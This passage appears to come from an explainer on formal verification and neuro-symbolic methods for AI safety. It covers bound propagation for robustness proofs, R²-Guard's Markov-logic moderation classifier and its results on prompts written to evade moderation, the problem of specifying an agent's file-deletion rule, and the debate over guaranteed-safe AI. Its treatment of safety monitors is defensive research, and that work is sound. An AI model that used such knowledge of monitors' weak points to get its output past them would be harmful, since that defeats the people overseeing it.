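so z is certain to come out as "yes" after one update. Further updates are harder to cover, because z also affects x and y, and the program needs upper and lower bounds on all three. Such bounds tend to widen at each step.

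Manganas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, follow this approach for networks joined to exact probabilistic reasoning. They show that exact verification is intractable in general and instead pass bounds through both the network and the symbolic part. Their method scaled far better than exact solvers on digit addition, and they also used it to verify a safety property in a driving task. It verifies robustness in the same sense as the Markov logic certificates discussed earlier, but does not cover mean-field updates.

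A proof that an answer is stable does not show that it is correct. Proving that a car always stops for pedestrians requires a definition of "pedestrian" for every possible image. One approach uses a second trained network as the definition and translates both networks into logic. Marconato and colleagues point out that if the second network has learned the wrong concept of a pedestrian, the proof is about the wrong property.

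### Markov logic in content moderation

Some safety tasks for language models already come with named predicates. For example, moderation systems sort text into categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses Markov logic to combine the scores for these categories.

Existing classifiers estimate the probability that a text belongs to each category. Rules then connect the categories, for example "instructions for self-harm are self-harm" and "self-harm is unsafe". The output is the marginal probability that the text is unsafe. With only a few categories, the program can sum over all possible worlds exactly. A second version uses probabilistic circuits to save time.

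The rules let weak signals add up. Suppose "unsafe" starts at even odds and two categories each imply it with a weight of 3. The probability of "unsafe" stays at about 0.50 if both categories score 0.01, but rises to 0.62 if one rises to 0.4 and to 0.72 if both do. Kang and Li report that their system outperformed LlamaGuard, a moderation model from Meta, by about 30% on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, and by about 60% on prompts written to evade moderation.

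### Where no predicate exists

Much of what a general-purpose assistant does has no such list of categories. Consider an agent that manages someone's files, under the rule that it may delete only files the user asked it to delete:

Delete(f) ⇒ Requested(f)

A program can read Delete(f) directly from the agent's commands. Requested(f) is harder to determine because it depends on what the user meant by "clear out the old drafts". Another network would have to classify each file, and it could make mistakes that checking the rule would not reveal. For an instruction such as "don't mislead the user", even the choice of objects is unclear, since a reply can mislead by omission.

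Supporters of formal methods think people can specify more than they do now. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Kirchheim and Ortmeier argue more modestly that written rules let people read a system's biases. Their detector's rule about beards could lead it to flag some people as abnormal, and a purely neural detector could have the same bias without anyone being able to read it.

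In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that strong guarantees are achievable for the physical world. A proof applies to a model of the world, and he argues that nobody can build and maintain models detailed enough to rule out the harms people worry about most. The 2023 study of shortcuts raises doubts on a smaller scale, since its systems obeyed a correct rule but failed to learn the intended meaning of ten digits. In the file deletion example, the rule is worth enforcing because it blocks deletions that nobody could have requested, but someone still has to test the network that interprets the request.
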